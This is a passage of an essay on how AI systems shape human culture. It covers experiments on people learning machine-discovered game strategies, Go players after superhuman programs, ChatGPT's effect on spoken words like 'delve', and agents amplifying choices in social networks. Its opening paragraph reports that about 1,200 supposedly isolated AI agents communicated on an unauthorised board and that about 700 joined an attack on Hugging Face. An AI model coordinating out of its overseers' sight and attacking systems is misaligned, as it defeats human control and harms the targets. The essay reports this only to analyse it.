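The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as the work of people behind the scenes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Chassang thinks there is a plausible case that memes were replicating and undergoing selection, as visible successes helped some agents persuade others. The agents certainly influenced one another on a large scale. But many agents can join one plan without any competition between versions of it, and these agents were all working on similar tasks. To find out whether selection occurred, someone would have to trace rival messages through the board and check whether the ones agents reused had features the others lacked.

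## Whether people learn and pass on what machines produce

Something that AI agents invent becomes part of human culture only when people learn it and can then teach it to one another without the agents. If the agents invent it on a message board that no person reads, for example, human culture doesn't change.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether people can learn and pass on strategies that machines discover (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2026). Their 1,155 participants played a points game in groups, and half of the groups started with some machine players that had found a better way to play. The experiment follows from the machine culture framework, in which machines can supply variation that people then transmit and select.

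### Three losses first

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links. A link could cost 50 points or pay up to 400, and a player saw only the links leading out of the point she had reached. If she always took the biggest immediate gain, she could collect 200 points ten times, for a total of 2,000. The links worth 400 lay beyond three losses. A player who accepted those losses first could score 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. (The exact totals varied from network to network.)

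People avoided this route. The odds of their taking a path with three losses were less than a third of the odds under random moves. The machine players were small programs that learned by trial and error. They too settled at first on taking the biggest gain, but they had found the better strategy after 20,000 practice games. Those games took about five minutes, the same time in which the first human players tried six networks.

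The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, machines filled three of the eight places in the first generation. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Players in later generations each saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They watched that player solve a network, repeated the moves, tried the network by themselves, and did the same with three more networks. Then they solved four networks for the next generation to watch. These networks were new, so memorising a route didn't help.

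Of the 600 people in the human-only groups, one found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In every group that started with machines, people learned it at first. Nine of these groups still used it in the last generation, but it died out in the other six.

Brinkmann and colleagues call those nine cases permanent, but they observed only four generations of people. In the first generation that learned from others, the groups with machines outscored the human-only groups by about 405 points on average. By the last generation, the lead was about 229 points. The margins of error overlap, so some of this decline may be chance, but if the lead kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve roughly every four generations.

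### What kept the strategy alive

Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions: the strategy must be hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. Their pilot experiments failed when the strategy was too simple, because people found it without machines, and when it required a long and exact series of moves, because people could not pass it on.

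The third condition seems to explain why this experiment turned out differently from an earlier one. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, people learned in a single chain, and an algorithm placed in the chain improved their results only for a while. They also copied the algorithm less often than they copied people who had done equally well. *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's plan for the new experiment, replaced the chains with groups so that later participants could choose successful people to learn from. In the experiment, about 87% of them chose the highest scorer they could see. But the experiment also hid which players were machines, which may have helped.

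Computer simulations also suggest that it matters how people choose whom to learn from. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the machines' benefit disappeared when simulated learners picked someone at random instead of the best performer. In the 2026 simulations, the strategy also failed to spread when luck had a large effect on scores, because learners couldn't tell who was playing well. Good players were easy to identify in the real game, from which the researchers had removed about 9% of the networks, the ones in which taking the biggest gain worked better than accepting losses.

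This result bears on Sperber's objection to memes because the participants' own tendencies pulled them away from the strategy. If they had mostly rebuilt it from what was already in their heads, they would have drifted back to taking the biggest gain. In the nine groups where the strategy lasted, most of the information must therefore have come from earlier players. Each learner still had to work out a general rule from four examples rather than just repeat moves.

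This partly supports Dennett's account. The game shows that a useful practice can spread when learners see only what others do, with no explanation. But many of these learners could say what they were doing, unlike the students who improved the rolling wheel. In each later generation of the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that one should accept losses. In the one human-only group that found the strategy, four of the last generation's eight players learned it and four described it, probably the same four.

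Players could state the rule without knowing why it worked. The researchers had assigned each point in the network to a hidden level, and the 400-point links were available only from the highest level. A player could write "take the losses early" without knowing this, just as a cook can know that the ash is important without knowing the chemistry. Thomas Eisenmann, a lead author, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can give people new skills if the discoveries are comprehensible. The experiment supports the weaker claim that people must be able to learn them.

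Some machine discoveries fail even that test. Brinkmann and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can use its predictions but have not gained a new intuition for how proteins fold. Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that AI systems trained on one another's output might pass on methods that people can't follow, splitting human and machine culture, which would be close to what Blackmore expects.

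### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. A program stronger than any human estimated the chance of winning after each move and after the alternatives, which required evaluating 58 billion positions. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and such moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

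These results are consistent both with players copying the programs' moves and with players learning the reasons for them. Because a program judged the moves, a player who had memorised the reply a program rates highest would score well without understanding it. A move that is new in the record of human games may also have been copied from a machine. The claim that the programs caused the change is based on the timing of the change, and the paper says only that they "may have" prompted players to explore.

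Positions that nobody could have prepared for would be more informative. If players also improved in those positions, they must have learned something more general than a list of moves, as the participants in the network game did. There is some evidence of this from chess, where research cited by Brinkmann and colleagues found that grandmasters could apply an idea extracted from a chess program after seeing a few examples of it.

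Go and chess also meet the third condition unusually well, because the rules determine who won. A teacher who tries a machine's lesson plan or a manager who follows its hiring advice may wait years for a result and then not know what caused it.

### "Delve"

People get no score for their choice of words. ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, especially "delve". More frequent use of "delve" in writing wouldn't show that people had learned it, because they may have pasted in the chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and they have since extended the study to podcasts released up to April 2026.

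They first had GPT models polish emails, essays, scientific abstracts and other texts that people had written, and noted which words became more common. Then they collected podcasts and used a program to remove those that sounded scripted, which left 824,634 episodes.

To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they built a *synthetic control* for each word. This is a mixture of other words, ones that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that the mixture rose and fell with the word in question before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the two separate after that date, the gap is the estimated effect. For "delve", the gap was positive at first and later became negative:

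| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release, compared with the control | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

"Delve" turned up in about 144 science and technology episodes for every 100 predicted by the control. The early rise in education podcasts could be chance (p = 0.06), and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly).

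It is hard to show that ChatGPT caused this. It became available to everyone at once, so there was no unexposed group of English speakers for comparison, and nobody knows which podcasters used it. ChatGPT may instead have picked up words that were already coming into fashion. To check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months and found no such rise, which makes a slow trend unlikely. The check doesn't show how the words reached the speakers, who may have got "delve" from the chatbot, from an article written with it, or from a colleague.

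Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used the alternative. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

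This shows that a chatbot can change the words people use, at least for a few minutes. People influence one another's words to a similar degree. The main difference is that millions of people talk to the same chatbot.

These results confirm Dennett's point that people can pick up an item of culture without noticing it. They provide little evidence about *useful* practices, since "mug" is no better than "cup". "Delve" also probably did not spread mainly because of its own features. Yakura and colleagues think it appealed because it sounds sophisticated, but it had sounded that way long before 2022. The new factor was a very popular source that began to use it constantly.

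Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI had begun to offer a newer model free. It fell below its level before ChatGPT, which suggests that people were avoiding the word, since a change in ChatGPT's output alone would probably have returned it to that level. However, later GPT models also remove "delve" from text they edit. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed at their higher levels, perhaps because fewer people connect them with chatbots.

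### Newer and more alike

Many people worry that if everyone consults the same model, everyone will talk and think alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speakers have ten words for the same thing and use them equally often. Two speakers picked at random will then use the same word 10% of the time. If 30% of all uses come to follow one chatbot that always uses the same word, that word's share rises to 37%, each of the others falls to 7%, and the chance of a match rises to 18%. If the 30% is split evenly among five chatbots that each use a different word, the chance is only about 11%. In this example, most of the loss of variety comes from having a single source, and models from five companies would have the same effect as one if they all used the same word.

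The podcasts show less loss of variety than one might fear. Words that ChatGPT favours became more common, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words it avoids. However, they measured the share of episodes that contain a word at least once, which could miss a speaker who still says "explore" but half as often. They regard loss of variety as a future concern and don't claim to have measured it.

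The Go study found that players became more inventive, but it measured this by comparing their moves with past games. Players could all depart from tradition and still converge on the same new moves. Finding out whether they did would require comparing them with their contemporaries.

In the network game, by the last generation, everyone in the groups with machines had learned from a machine, directly or through other people, and no chain of learning from a first-generation human had survived. Part of this would have happened without machines, because most chains end when most people copy the top scorer. The groups with machines benefited as long as the strategy kept working, but a group in which everybody plays the same way has few other strategies to try if the rules change.

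Yakura and colleagues add that new human writing may protect less well against model collapse, because people who have begun to talk like the models no longer produce language fully independent of them.

### Agents that follow the crowd

People also learn from how many others have made a choice, and AI agents can add to that number. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared five language models with people in a paper published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, according to the Russian newspaper article *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (Век, 2026). They used two earlier surveys, in which 277 people judged energy policies and 284 people decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. The questions stated how many others already supported the policy or used the app. When the models answered similar questions, they generally needed fewer examples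 of other people's choices than the survey respondents did before making the same choice.

A small difference of this kind can greatly affect how far a choice spreads through a network. Suppose a woman will switch apps once three of her friends have, and two already have. If another friend is an agent that switches once two of its own friends have, it can supply her third example. She then switches too, which gives her own friends one more example. Feng and colleagues ran 155,520 simulations on 18 networks of real friendships among American teenagers, replacing some of the people with agents. The more agents there were, the further a choice spread, and even a fairly small share of agents made a difference.

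The spreading took place only in simulations, not on a real platform, and a model answering a survey question about an app has no one to pass the app on to. If the result holds up, it does not favor good ideas, because an agent that is quick to follow others will also copy their bad choices. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about research by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, reports that groups of AI agents can agree completely on a wrong decision. People might mistake that agreement for independent support, much as the Music Lab's visitors downloaded songs because of false download counts.

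### Who chooses the examples

Recommender systems, the programs that select which posts, videos or books to show someone, now do much of the filtering that Dennett expected rival editors to do. The network game had a filter too, since each learner saw only five of the eight earlier players.

Suppose just one of those eight knows the best strategy. If each of eight learners sees a separate random selection of five, the chance that none of them sees that player is (3/8)^8, or about 0.04%. If a program shows all eight learners the same random five, the chance is 3/8, or about 38%. A shared selection can therefore lose a good idea in one step, even if the program isn't biased against it. Personal recommendations avoid this danger unless they show everyone the same few favourites.

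The information the filter displays may matter even more. Participants in the game saw accurate average scores, and in the simulations the machines' strategy failed to spread when learners had no reliable way to tell who was doing well. A recommender usually records clicks and viewing time rather than results. It may record that a million people watched a video about baking bread, but not how many of their loaves rose. Useful practices can spread among people who don't understand them only if something else favours the practices that work, and popularity often does this badly.

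A chatbot filters more severely because it typically gives one answer, whereas the game offered five players to compare. It also writes the answer, so users can't easily check the record of whoever thought of it first. They can ask for alternatives or try another company's model, and people do develop their own filters against chatbots. For example, some readers learned from one another to distrust any text containing "delve". But somebody had to notice the word first, and hardly anyone in the picture-guessing game noticed what the chatbot was doing.
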